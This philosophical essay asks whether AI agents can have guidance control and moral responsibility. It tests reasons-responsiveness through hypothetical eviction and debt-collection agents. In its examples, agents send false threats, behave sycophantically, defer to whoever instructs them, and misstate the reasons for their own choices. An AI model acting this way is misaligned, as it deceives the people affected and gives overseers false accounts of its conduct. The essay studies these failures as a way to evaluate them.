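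Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller partly anticipate this. They say that detecting something is less than representing it, and they accept that one could reasonably require a system to use what it detects to become aware of reasons to act. They treat this requirement as part of the knowledge condition, which they discuss separately. This division is reasonable, but it means that their argument about control establishes rather little on its own.

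For control, Fischer and Ravizza also require that an outsider be able to make sense of which reasons the agent recognizes and which it misses. We understand the alarm's pattern in terms of particles in the air, not danger, though it may seem to pass this test because the pattern is easy to understand. It rings for burning curtains, toast and sometimes steam, but not for a gas leak. We can check this by changing one thing at a time, as we did with the heater company. If we fill an empty house with the same smoke, the alarm rings just as loudly. If we keep the danger and remove the smoke, as with carbon monoxide, it stays silent.

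So the pattern has to make sense as a pattern of *reasons*. A language model is far more likely to meet this requirement than an alarm. When told about a gas leak, a swimmer who has sunk without a sound, or a child locked in a hot car, it will usually say that someone should act at once, though the three descriptions share few words.

A wide range of responses is not enough if none of them is to a moral reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sripada considers a program that plays the video game Space Invaders. It adjusts its moves to the circumstances and knows which moves are available and which are likely to work, so it seems to have some form of control and knowledge. Yet nobody thinks it deserves praise for saving the Earth's cities from aliens. One explanation Sripada offers is that it has no access to moral reasons. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* concludes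 more generally that machines would not seem to be moral agents even if we granted them control and knowledge of what they do. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, however, the program lacks guidance control in the first place because it recognises no moral reasons.

### Marta and the neighbour's shout

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think the real difficulty for AI lies in knowledge. A responsible agent must be aware of what it is doing, whether that is right or wrong, what will probably follow, and what else it could do. They count an agent as aware of something if it has a belief-like state that it can reason from, report and act on. A driver who gets home while thinking about something else was aware of the traffic lights in this sense. Such a state doesn't require felt experience, so they see no reason why an AI system couldn't have one.

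They find three of the four items unproblematic. Trading programs already predict consequences and compare alternatives. As for right and wrong, they say a system needs only a function that labels each act, in given circumstances, as permissible or impermissible. The system can improve this function by learning. But such a function seems insufficient. The heater company could print "permissible" beside every result of its recall formula without giving any more weight to burns. A label like this amounts to awareness of wrongness only if the system treats it as a reason, and whether it can do so is the original question.

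The fourth item is awareness of an act as one's own. In Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's example, the authorities have handed out a substance that changes the colour of your nose if you have COVID-19. Marta, who believes that infected people should stay at home, takes it and looks carefully in the mirror. She is infected, but she sees no change because the light in her room has suddenly shifted, and she sets off for the cinema. She isn't responsible for going out infected, since she has no idea that she is doing it. Then a neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". They say that Marta is still not responsible if she believes this but doesn't realise that she is the Marta in question. To be responsible, she needs the belief that she would express by saying "*I* am going to the cinema with COVID-19".

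Philosophers call this first-person, or *de se*, awareness, and more ordinary information does not seem to supply it. Adapting an argument by David Lewis, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine two robots: C3PO, which names aloud what is happening around it, and R2D2, which only beeps. Both know everything about their surroundings that could be written in a book, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. It seems that neither could work out from this which robot it is.

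Whether an AI system could have first-person awareness therefore depends on what such awareness is, and philosophers disagree. Some explain it in terms of conscious experience. If they are right, we can't yet say whether an AI system could be responsible, because we don't know what a system needs in order to be conscious. Sebastián has proposed instead that its basic form comes from the role certain states play in keeping a system going, and the 2021 paper finds no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't maintain itself. Others deny that first-person awareness is a special kind of representation. If they are right, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say, there are good reasons to think our intuitions about AI and responsibility are unjustified.

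We may be able to make progress without settling this. The neighbour's shout doesn't make Marta turn round because she doesn't realise it is about her. Once she does, her belief that infected people should stay at home applies to what she is doing. Suppose that an AI agent, Agent 7, reads in a log, "Agent 7 has deleted a customer's records". We can ask whether it stops deleting, restores the records and tells the customer, and whether it does something different, such as sending a warning, when the log names Agent 8. An agent that did both reliably would have the part of first-person awareness that matters for control. It might still lack whatever C3PO lacks, but it is not obvious that responsibility requires that too.

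This matters even for those who treat knowledge and control as separate conditions. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) explains that, on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a mechanism is an agent's own only if the agent sees itself as the author of what that kind of mechanism produces. An agent that could not connect the log with itself could hardly see itself as the author of what the log records.

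### Responding to reasons without feeling anything

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave open whether responsibility requires consciousness. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that it does not. "Consciousness" here means felt experience, such as the pain of a burn. Semler lists four capacities that moral agency seems to require: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Semler argues that a system could have each of them without feeling anything.

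Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. Suppose Aleks can get home quickly by a path on which he would injure a bystander, or slowly by a path on which he would hurt nobody. If he is *sensitive* to moral considerations, he picks out the injury as morally relevant. If he also *recognises moral reasons*, he counts the injury against taking the short path. The third part is the ability to change his decision accordingly, so that he would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. Semler confusingly calls this "regulative control", Fischer's phrase for the power to do otherwise, but it is much closer to reactivity.

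None of the three obviously requires feeling. A system could learn from a witness that someone is in pain, count the pain against an act, and choose another act. One objection is that responding to a reason means feeling moved by it. Semler replies that we often decide without any such feeling, or against it. If we learned that someone had made a series of sensible moral decisions uninfluenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to moral reasons.

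A better objection is that an agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain to understand why hurting anyone matters, even if it hasn't felt every kind of pain. Semler points out that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what an octopus's suffering is like. But everyone who knows this has felt pain. The example shows that we can understand that it is wrong to cause suffering very unlike our own, but leaves open whether an agent that has never felt anything could understand this. Semler concedes that no known entity has moral understanding without consciousness, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. Defenders of the consciousness requirement now have to explain what feeling adds to the knowledge that pain is bad, that people want to avoid it, and that a particular act will cause it.

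Semler also imagines a being that functions exactly as a human being does but feels nothing. It harms someone, explains why that was wrong and offers compensation. It's hard to see what else a theory of reasons-responsiveness could require of it. But Semler stipulates that this being can do everything we can, and we can't stipulate that about an AI system. So if Semler's argument works, lack of feeling doesn't disqualify AI systems, but it remains to be shown that any particular system qualifies.

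The fourth capacity, understanding, is more useful for telling candidates apart. Someone could follow a moral rulebook, giving each reason the weight the book assigns, and have no idea why the rules are as they are. According to a list of abilities Semler borrows from the philosopher Alison Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. The definition of guidance control does not include understanding, but an agent without these abilities would miss reasons once a case fell outside the book, and in ways that made little sense.

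Semler accepts that people who put emotion at the centre of responsibility will not be persuaded. On Shoemaker's view, for example, an AI system that felt nothing might at best have the status he gives companies, which are answerable for their decisions but are not fitting targets of anger.

### Whether a language model has reasons at all

Keshet holds that a responsible agent takes on commitments, which it can keep, break or disown. To do that, its internal states must mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its acts as its own. He argues that language models lack both, an objection that does not depend on whether they have feelings. He compares a model's words to a thermometer's display, which is about the temperature only for the people who read it. A thermometer that displays the wrong temperature is faulty, but it is not mistaken in the way a person is who thinks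 there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one.

Keshet claims that models also fail Fischer and Ravizza's kind of condition, because statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern their behaviour. His argument therefore bears on guidance control, even if it seems to rest on a different theory of responsibility. He applies the claim even to models that work through intermediate steps. Such a model may produce several explanations and pick the most frequent or the most consistent, but on his view it does not weigh them against one another as reasons.

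List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers the general form of this argument by distinguishing levels of description, as he also does for companies. We can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips, as a series of logical operations, or as a program playing chess. The third description can be true even though chess doesn't appear in the first. Similarly, "it is computing probabilities" and "it refused because the request would hurt someone" could both be true of a model.

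Whether the second description is true is a further question. List cites the argument that a system trained only to predict text might come to have states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He also cites research that found individual artificial neurons in language models that encode places and dates. So we can't conclude that a model represents nothing just because developers trained it to predict text. But this evidence concerns knowledge of facts such as where Toronto is, not the ability to recognise that someone's pain counts against an act.

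Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller suggest a reply to the thermometer objection. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, an internal state represents something if the system succeeds at its tasks by using the state's connection with that thing, and if some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised the successful behaviour. A trained model has learned from feedback, unlike a thermometer. Gudmunsen (2023) notes in *Artificial Moral Agency* that theories tying representation to evolution are less favourable to AI, so the reply depends on learning being able to play the same role as evolution.

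Even then, a state that survived training may have the function of tracking approval rather than wrongness, because developers reward a model for answers that people approve of. The same difficulty arose with the heater company, which treated burns only as evidence about lawsuits. No general theory of representation will settle which of the two a state tracks.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current language models already respond to reasons to some degree. It claims that no fixed recipe could handle demanding conversations with people, so a model that handles them must be tracking its users' reasons, and that a model that can respond to their reasons can presumably respond to its own. The first step is plausible, but the second needs more support. A con artist, for example, tracks his victim's reasons closely but gives them no weight. *Against Coercion* also says that weak responsiveness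 is enough, by which it seems to mean that an agent needn't be perfectly rational. That is right, but on Fischer and Ravizza's theory weak responsiveness is enough only for reactivity, not for receptivity. If it were enough for both, Edwina, who would have held back only for a Yankees cap, would be a responsible agent.

In Keshet's best example, a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them. He says that it has no capacity to reconcile the two or to treat either as binding. People also contradict themselves in this way, especially when asked to argue a case, and it would count against a person only if she couldn't see the problem when shown both statements. We can show a model both statements too, so Keshet would need to show by testing that models lack this capacity, but he infers it from how they work.

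Inspecting a model's internal states is not yet a reliable alternative. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, describes attempts to read a model's beliefs from those states. The methods failed under changes as basic as negating a sentence. Fleig-Goldstein expects reading beliefs this way to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, and proposes judging a system's commitments by how its behaviour holds up as its circumstances change.

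### Which process do we test?

Every clause in the definition of guidance control refers to the process that produced the act, and Fleig-Goldstein points out that it isn't clear how to identify that process in an AI system. It might be the weights, the weights together with a prompt, or a whole agent that also has tools and a memory.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the language model, the tools, and the "wrapper", which is the software that coordinates them. The wrapper sends the model a task description, and the model returns text and instructions for the tools, which the wrapper must approve. The paper makes the wrapper the focal point for responsibility, as a stand-in for its designer's intentions. This is a sensible way to identify who should answer for a failure, but the wrapper may be ordinary code that recognises no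 reasons. List thinks that free will belongs to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer it runs on, just as we say that a person is free and not that her brain is. This favours the whole agent, but he is contrasting the system with its hardware, which leaves open how much of the software to include.

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to send eviction notices. The company's prompt tells the model to send one to any tenant who is sixty days behind with the rent and to disregard excuses. A tenant writes that she paid on time and that her bank has admitted losing the payment. The agent sends her a notice anyway. Testers then find the following:

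| What we hold fixed | What we vary | Does the bank's mistake make a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The prompt and the tenant's circumstances | Yes. Under an ordinary prompt, the model says that the company shouldn't evict her |
| The weights and this prompt | The tenant's circumstances | No, but a graver reason would, such as a tenant on life support |
| The whole agent, if its software never passes tenants' letters to the model | The tenant's circumstances | No, and neither would any other reason she might write about |

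The model looks receptive in the first row, barely responsive in the second, and unable to access the reason in the third. Someone could pick the first row to blame the AI system or the third to excuse it.

The first row is the wrong choice. Weights produce nothing without a prompt, so this row describes what the model does under instructions other than those that produced the notice. Using it is like judging what a man did in a rage by how he reasons when he is calm.

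It is harder to decide whether the company's prompt is part of the process or only one of the things the process takes into account. An employee whose manager tells her to disregard excuses has a new reason to weigh against others, and we don't usually say that the instruction has become part of her. The prompt seems to work the same way if a sufficiently strong reason would lead the model to depart from it, as in the case of life support. If no reason would, the prompt works more like a filter, and we should count it as part of the process. In our case the model is then a little like Fred, who would leave his house only if it were on fire, and it is doubtful that this is enough control.

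The third row differs because the model never received the letter. It is in the position Acme's committee would have been in if the chemist's report had never arrived. The model has the excuse of ignorance, and the agent as a whole could not have recognised the reason against its act. Todd and Tognazzini's clause would therefore excuse the agent, but the company that wrote the software has no such excuse.

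Randomness adds a complication that does not arise with thermostats or committees. Because a model's outputs are sampled, it may refuse to send the notice on one run and send it on the next. If we run it often enough, we will probably find a run in which it does something else, but weak reactivity requires that it do so *for a reason*. To tell whether it does, we have to compare how often it refuses with and without that reason. Suppose the model refuses in three runs out of a hundred when the tenant doesn't mention the bank's mistake. If it refuses in eighty when the tenant does mention it, the model is reacting to the mistake, but if it still refuses in only three, it is not.

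Memory matters too. The model's weights are fixed, so if the tenant convinces it today, it will have no record of the exchange tomorrow. An agent that keeps a file of past mistakes and consults it before each notice may do better. Memory also bears on Keshet's example of promises, because it is much easier to find an agent that stands by what it said when we look at a whole agent with a memory instead of separate conversations.

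### What AI can borrow from the corporate case

The arguments for corporate responsibility help AI systems on some points and not on others:

| | Corporation | AI system | Does the corporate argument carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-like and goal-like states | Records, targets and policies that guide what members do | Internal states that guide what the system does | Yes |
| Views that its makers don't share | A board can commit a firm to a device that every director opposes | A model can give answers that none of its developers holds | Yes, though by a different route |
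| Consciousness | Not in the company, but in its members | Perhaps nowhere | Only in part |
| Noticing moral reasons | Members notice them, and procedures pass them on | The system must notice them itself | No |
| Repairing a blind spot | The company can set up a new channel | Usually the developer or the operator has to do it | No |
| Standing by its word | Members have agreed to act on what officers say | Depends on the software and people around the model | Only for some whole agents |

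The first row is the best supported. If we count a company's policies as beliefs and goals because of what they do, we can't refuse to count an AI system's internal states the same way merely because it is a machine. Gudmunsen thinks the case may even be easier to make for AI systems, since there are fewer questions about where their decisions take place. In a company, the relevant states are spread over people, files and habits.

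The example of corporations gives less support than it seems to for the view that moral agents need not be conscious. As Semler notes, a company that is not itself conscious still has conscious members. A defender of the consciousness requirement can say that this is why companies can be moral agents. So the case for moral agents that neither are conscious nor have conscious members has to rest on arguments like Semler's.

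The most important difference is who notices moral reasons. Gudmunsen imagines a workers' union, United Employees, which also protects workers who haven't joined it, because they are morally no different from members and ignoring them would be abhorrent. The union can respond to this reason only because some members saw it and persuaded the others. A union of psychopaths could not have responded to it. Gudmunsen says an AI system is like the union of psychopaths in this respect.

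Gudmunsen leaves open the possibility that AI systems could respond to moral reasons. They would need a capacity of their own to do so, and nothing in principle rules this out, though Gudmunsen judged in 2023 that no system yet had enough of it. Language models have since become much better at discussing moral questions, so that judgement needs fresh evidence. Human moral understanding does reach a model through training, but only as a record, in an enormous quantity of text in which people accuse, excuse and apologise to one another. A union member can stand up in a meeting and object to something that nobody has objected to before, whereas a model would have to extend what it has learned to the new case. But people also learn most of their morality from others and then extend it, so this doesn't show that a model can't.

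The eviction agent is less able than a company to repair itself, but this difference affects blame more than control. Pettit can blame a company for never setting up a system to catch its mistakes, but the agent can't normally retrain itself or rewrite the software that withholds the letters. We can therefore rarely blame it for failing to fix a blind spot. That complaint is better directed at the property company, which could have fixed it. The agent's promises are also weaker than those of a company's officers. If it promises the tenant another month, she can rely on this only if the promise reaches whatever sends the notices.

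AI systems have one advantage over companies, which is that we can test them better. Nobody can take BP back to 2010 and change one fact to see whether it would still have cut corners, so we have to rely on minutes, interviews and what the company did on other occasions. But we can run the eviction agent's decision a thousand times with the bank's letter and a thousand times without it, and so carry out the scenarios that Fischer and Ravizza ask us to imagine. This is simplest for a model whose weights and prompt we have kept. It is harder for a whole agent, because its memory and tools may have changed since it sent the notice.

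## Real responsiveness and its imitations

Repeated runs with and without the bank's letter would show whether the letter affects the eviction agent's decision, but not how. The agent might hold back because the tenant has already paid, or it might hold back whenever it receives a document with a bank's name at the top. In the second case, it isn't responding to the moral reason against evicting her.

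### Acting for a reason and acting in line with one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the reasons that favour an act from the reasons that someone acts on. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, that is a good reason for a finance minister to introduce it. But a corrupt minister might introduce it to help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. She acts in line with the reason about children's health but not *for* that reason, because it is not what guides her.

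We can often tell the difference by asking what she would have done if the facts had been different. If her husband had sold the company, she would probably have lost interest in the tax, though the children would have needed it just as much. But reasons-responsiveness is a capacity, so she may be able to respond to children's health even though she did not, which is partly why we blame her. Similarly, a single answer, whether flattering or sensible, does not show whether a language model can respond to arguments.

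A man who runs into a burning house to rescue a child, but only because he expects a reward, is a harder case. He acts on the fact that the child is in danger, so in one sense he acts for the right reason. But he does not respond to that fact as a moral reason, one that has to do with the value of the child's life. Some philosophers say he lacks the desire to save the child for her own sake. Others say he lacks a kind of knowledge, such as knowing how to treat the child's danger as the reason it is. The knowledge view is easier to apply to AI systems, because we can observe how a system treats a fact even if we cannot agree whether it desires anything. On either view, we would expect the man to stay outside if there were no reward, just as the heater company would leave its heaters in place if nobody could sue.

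### Four ways to change an answer without responding to the argument

Suppose a debt-collection firm tells an AI agent to write to Daniel, who owes £600, and warn him that bailiffs will come to his home on Friday unless he pays. The firm has no court order, so nobody is coming. An employee who reads the draft objects: "This is false, but he'll believe it, and he may go to a loan shark to pay us." The agent apologises, withdraws the draft and writes an honest letter. Her argument seems to have persuaded it, but at least four other things could have produced the same change.

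One imitation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whatever the merits. A sycophantic agent would have put the bailiffs back if the employee had changed her mind an hour later. The philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, it calls for new questions designed to stop a model from succeeding by guessing the answer we want to hear. Giving weight to what someone wants isn't always sycophantic, however. If Daniel asks the firm not to phone him at work, his request is itself a reason not to. A sycophantic agent would go along with any request from anyone.

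The agent may instead have reacted to the wording. Perhaps "loan shark" tends to appear in text about wrongdoing, and the agent would have kept the threat if the employee had made the same point without that phrase. Its good behaviour would then be luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who leaves for an appointment at five o'clock because she sees a stopped clock that happens to show five. She leaves at the right time, but the fact that it is five o'clock does not guide her.

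Or the agent may have deferred to an authority, treating the employee's word as settling what is right. Deference and sycophancy look alike until two people disagree. A sycophantic agent agrees with whoever is talking to it, while a deferential one might follow the firm's lawyer even with Daniel pleading in the chat. Neither agent needs an argument, so the employee could simply have said, "Trust me, this is wrong."

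Finally, the agent may have apologised and rewritten the letter because people often do so after similar objections in the text it learned from. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that Haas and colleagues, who wrote the roadmap, call the difficulty of telling such imitation apart from moral reasoning the *facsimile problem*. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that a facsimile lacks stable underlying commitments. This imitation is the hardest to detect because people's replies to arguments depend roughly on how good the arguments are, so a system that copied those replies well would be moved by good arguments more often than by bad ones.

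### The Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen imagines a machine that makes moral decisions entirely by copying humans. In this thought experiment, computer scientists in the distant future collect snapshots of human moral decisions for almost any circumstance. Each snapshot records the physical facts, the context, the decision-maker's role, and what the decision-maker did. The Moral Decision Machine gathers the same kinds of facts about its own situation, finds a relevantly identical snapshot, and does what the person in it did.

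Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds adequately to moral reasons. The moral reasons in a situation depend on its ordinary facts, and the machine matches those facts. The person in the snapshot responded to the reasons those facts gave, so the machine also responds to them when it repeats the person's act. If this is right, a machine can respond to moral reasons without having emotions or reducing morality to a set of rules.

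One objection is that the machine would be inconsistent. Suppose it is negotiating with a hostage-taker and copies a very cautious negotiator. The hostage-taker refuses to surrender, so the machine looks for a new snapshot and copies an aggressive negotiator who storms the building. Gudmunsen replies that the machine may seem erratic but not morally incompetent. That may be too generous if the question is whether the machine has guidance control, which requires that an outsider be able to make sense of the pattern in how it responds to reasons. The hostages' safety would count for much at noon and little at one o'clock only because the machine had switched to a different person's record. The designers could fix this by using snapshots of people with similar temperaments, so the objection applies more to this version of the machine than to the general idea.

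A more important question is what "relevantly identical" means. No two situations are exactly alike, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore. Gudmunsen suggests that a driver on his phone and a distracted driver may count as the same in some cases, and that the designers would adjust how much difference to allow until most people agreed that the machine had missed nothing morally important. But recognising a moral reason largely means telling which features of a situation matter. If the designers do all of this in advance, much of the machine's receptivity is theirs, whereas a machine that can do it for situations they never considered is no longer merely copying.

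The machine would even respond to arguments. If a bystander objected to its plan, the machine would treat the objection as one of the facts of the situation, look for someone who had faced a similar objection, and do what that person did. Since many of those people listened to good objections, the machine often would too. It would go wrong with an argument that nobody in its records had heard, because it could only act on the nearest match. Gudmunsen compares it to a time traveller whose moral views are out of date in places but who still responds to reasons. Unlike the machine, though, a time traveller could learn from an explanation of what has changed.

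### Moral deference

Gudmunsen nevertheless denies that the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent, because it defers to the people in its records. In Alison Hills's example of moral deference, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat. When she realises that it raises moral questions, she asks a friend, who tells her that it is wrong. Eleanor knows that her friend is reliable, so she believes her and thinks no more about it. Many people feel that something has gone wrong here, though nothing would have been wrong if she had asked for the time of a train. They don't usually mind if children learn morality this way, or if an adult takes moral advice and thinks it over.

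Philosophers explain what is wrong with deference in different ways. Hills says Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She does not grasp why eating meat is wrong, so she might not see that eating chicken is wrong. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen say a belief she adopts by deferring does not express her own character. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa say it is very hard to know who is a better moral judge than oneself.

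Hills's explanation bears most directly on responsiveness, because Eleanor, like someone who only follows a moral rulebook, may miss reasons in new cases. Gudmunsen thinks this is no problem for the machine, because it responds adequately to moral reasons and therefore has moral understanding. But Gudmunsen also allows that the machine may be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons it acts for, and it is hard to see how both could be true. The second description seems more accurate, since the machine does the right thing about chicken only if someone in its records did.

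Eleanor is also in a better position than the machine. She defers to her friend because she has reason to think the friend is a reliable judge, and she would presumably stop if the friend began to recommend cruelty. The machine treats what the person in the snapshot did as settling the matter, whatever other evidence it has.

Gudmunsen extends the charge of deference to real AI systems, arguing that a system that learns from human feedback defers because it treats its supervisors' approval as settling what is right. A language model may also defer to the people who wrote the text it learned from, though this is a borderline case. However, how an agent acquired its way of judging is different from how it judges now. A child may first learn respect through threats of punishment, and later, as an adult, refuse to lie even for the parents who taught her not to.

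We can test whether the debt agent defers to its developer by having the developer tell it, without giving a reason, that the threat to Daniel is fine. If the agent puts the threat of bailiffs back in the letter, it defers. If it doesn't, it is not deferring to the developer about this letter, however the developer trained it. Its values might still not be its own, but that is a separate question about ownership.

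### Adapting without reflecting

Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots adapt to what people say but cannot reflect on it. Discourse ethics, a theory of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone could approve it as a participant in a reasoned discussion. When we speak seriously to each other, we imply that what we say is true, that it is right to say it, and that we mean it. Others can challenge any of these claims, and we can change course because of the reasons they give.

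Monti accepts that chatbots can correct mistakes and change their style when a user asks. But chatbots cannot question the guidelines their developers impose. If developers ban a word, the chatbot can't use it, and can't contest or revise the ban. Monti concludes that chatbots perform like participants in a conversation but lack participants' agency.

The ability to contest a rule is separate from the ability to break or change it. A newsreader whose channel bans a word cannot use it on air or change the rule, but she can tell her editor that the rule is silly. We would say that she responds to reasons about the rule because she can contest it. A chatbot can also write that a rule is mistaken and explain why, unless its training prevents this. We can test separately whether those words affect its conduct. If the debt agent refuses to send the letter because the threat is false, it has questioned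 its instruction in the way that control requires, even if it cannot rewrite the firm's policy.

Monti also makes an argument that testing cannot answer. On Habermas's view, people can vouch for what they say because they live in a shared world, with things to observe, relationships to honour and feelings to be sincere about. A chatbot's claims derive from those of the people who wrote its training text. Someone who accepts this will think a chatbot would only be performing, even if it contested its rules sensibly.

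### Could a rich enough pattern be the real thing?

The strongest reply to all of this comes from the theory of guidance control itself, whose clauses about responsiveness concern what a mechanism would do in different scenarios. We identified each imitation by describing a scenario in which it goes wrong, such as the employee changing her mind or making the same point without the words "loan shark". A system that never went wrong in such scenarios would follow good arguments in any words and from anyone, ignore bad ones, and apply what it had learned to cases that nobody had described before. Fischer compares responsiveness to solubility, and nobody asks whether sugar that always dissolves is *really* soluble. Similarly, the reply goes, a system with a rich enough pattern of responses is not imitating responsiveness, because responsiveness is that pattern.

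Some people think current systems already have much of this pattern. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, recommends judging AI systems by whether they reliably behave as a human moral agent would, and borrows Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". But Brophy is asking when a system is safe to use, sets responsibility aside, and assumes that the systems only simulate moral agency. One can accept this recommendation without accepting that the pattern is real responsiveness.

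Keshet rejects the reply because a system could match a person's inputs and outputs and still lack the meaningful states and commitments that he requires. But Fischer and Ravizza define receptivity and reactivity without mentioning that sort of meaning, so the objection is not decisive against their theory. He is right, though, that outputs of one kind are not enough. The theory requires the agent to *see* that there is sufficient reason against an act and to refrain *for* that reason, and we cannot establish either from a list of letters sent and withheld. But seeing a reason normally also affects things like what an agent concludes, what it says when we ask, and what it does about similar cases. If the pattern includes all of these, it seems to be enough for responsiveness.

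The reply still has limited force, because nobody ever observes the whole pattern. Testers see a few hundred cases, and two very different processes can produce the same results in all of them. A boy who has memorised the answers to his sums does as well as one who can add, until the teacher changes the numbers. How a system works inside therefore matters as evidence about the cases we haven't tried. If we know that a system copies, we should expect it to fail where it has nothing to copy. The suspicion of copying is therefore justified, even if a copier could become responsive.

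As with the eviction agent's prompt, the pattern of responses also depends on what we count as part of the process. Suppose an agent does whatever its supervisor approves, and she approves only what is right. Together they respond perfectly to moral reasons. But if we made the supervisor approve something cruel, the agent would do it. She seems to be outside the agent, so the agent responds only to her. It is harder to treat the Moral Decision Machine's records as outside the machine, and Gudmunsen considers them as much its own as our brains are ours. We can't determine from a pattern of responses whose responses they are, so we need the ownership condition to answer that question.

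### Five tests and a debt letter

If responsiveness is a pattern, we can look for it by changing one thing at a time. Each of the four imitations depends on something that a responsive agent would ignore, or ignores something that a responsive agent would notice. This suggests five tests:

1. Good arguments move the system and bad ones do not.
2. Irrelevant rewording makes no difference.
3. The change carries over to new cases.
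4. Conduct follows judgement.
5. The reason the system states is the one that made the difference.

Suppose testers try them on the debt agent, running each version a hundred times and counting how often the message goes out. All the figures are invented:

| Test | What the testers do | Times sent in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Give the agent its instruction and Daniel's file | 90 |
| 1 | Add the employee's argument | 6 |
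| 1 | Have her say only "I don't like this letter" | 81 |
| 1 | Have her say that Friday letters bring bad luck | 89 |
| 2 | Put her argument in dry legal prose | 9 |
| 2 | Put her argument in a hurried, misspelt note | 7 |
| 3 | Ask for a different misleading message, with her argument in the agent's memory | 22 |
| 3 | Ask for the same message, without her argument in memory | 85 |
| 4 | Give her argument, then a batch of two hundred letters and a deadline | 35 |
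| 5 | Give her argument, and add that the law allows false threats | 8 |
| 5 | Give her argument, but put a real court order in the file | 95 |

**Good and bad arguments.** Comparing responses to good and bad arguments tests receptivity, because an agent that recognises reasons has to distinguish them from things that merely sound like reasons. The employee's argument reduces the number of letters from 90 to 6, while expressing her dislike without an argument reduces it only to 81. So there may be some sycophancy, but it explains little of the change. The testers should also try an instruction from someone senior, given without reasons, to check for deference.

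They can then attack the argument itself. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's reasoning, on the theory that an imitation should fail under such challenges. For example, the employee might say, "Daniel gets letters like this all the time, so he won't believe it." A responsive agent could accept that this makes harm less likely and still point out that the firm would be trying to deceive him.

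The first row of the table shows, however, that without the employee's help the agent sends the letter nine times in ten, even though Daniel's file shows that there is no court order. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that moral tests often highlight the morally important features in advance, so they don't test the ability to find them among everything else. Here, the employee found the important feature for the agent. The agent can recognise this reason when someone points it out, but it is not good at noticing it on its own.

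**Rewording** a request also tests receptivity. The debt agent passes, since it sends the letter about equally often however the employee phrases her argument. This matters because *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant details shift the moral judgements of real models. But an agent that never changed its decision would also pass, so testers also need to change details that should matter. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

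**New cases.** The third test of receptivity is whether the pattern of reasons that an agent recognises makes sense across different situations. Eleanor would fail it if she went on eating chicken. The testers ask the agent to text another borrower, "Our agents were in your street this week." This is true, but the firm wants her to think that bailiffs are close. The message shares almost no words with Daniel's letter, so a reaction to wording would not carry over. With the employee's argument in memory, the agent sends the text 22 times instead of 85.

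The agent also should not apply the lesson too broadly. An honest letter about a real court date is frightening too, and an agent that refused to send it would have learned not to frighten people, rather than not to deceive them. Copying is harder to rule out, because people have probably written about misleading texts of this kind. The best test cases are therefore ones that nobody is likely to have discussed. UAB Reporter mentions one from the roadmap, about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

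**Conduct.** Conduct tests reactivity, because an agent can explain very well why a letter is wrong and then send it. Real models sometimes show this gap. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that they judge patients' responsibility much as people do but refuse to act on that judgement. In the batch of two hundred letters, the debt agent sends Daniel's 35 times. Suppose it writes in its notes on nearly every run that the letter would deceive him.

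Unlike a failure of receptivity, this does not suggest an excuse. The agent is like the thief who knows that she shouldn't steal. The other 65 runs show that it can act on the reason, even under a deadline. If it wrote the same notes but sent the letter every time, whatever the reason against it, we would have to conclude either that it could not act on its judgement or that the notes did not express a real judgement.

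**The stated reason.** The last test connects the two halves of responsiveness by checking whether the reason an agent recognises is the one it acts on. Suppose the debt agent says it has not sent a letter because the law forbids false threats. When the testers tell it that the law allows false threats, it still sends only 8 letters. When they put a real court order in the file, so that the threat is true, it sends 95. So it holds back because the threat is false, and its explanation is wrong.

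Language models often give mistaken explanations for what they do. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, a model's written reasoning can justify an answer without mentioning the hidden bias that produced it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models give sophisticated moral justifications for much cruder choices. People also misdescribe their reasons, and they sometimes act well without having the reason in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner safely after its engines lost all thrust and said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the lives at stake.

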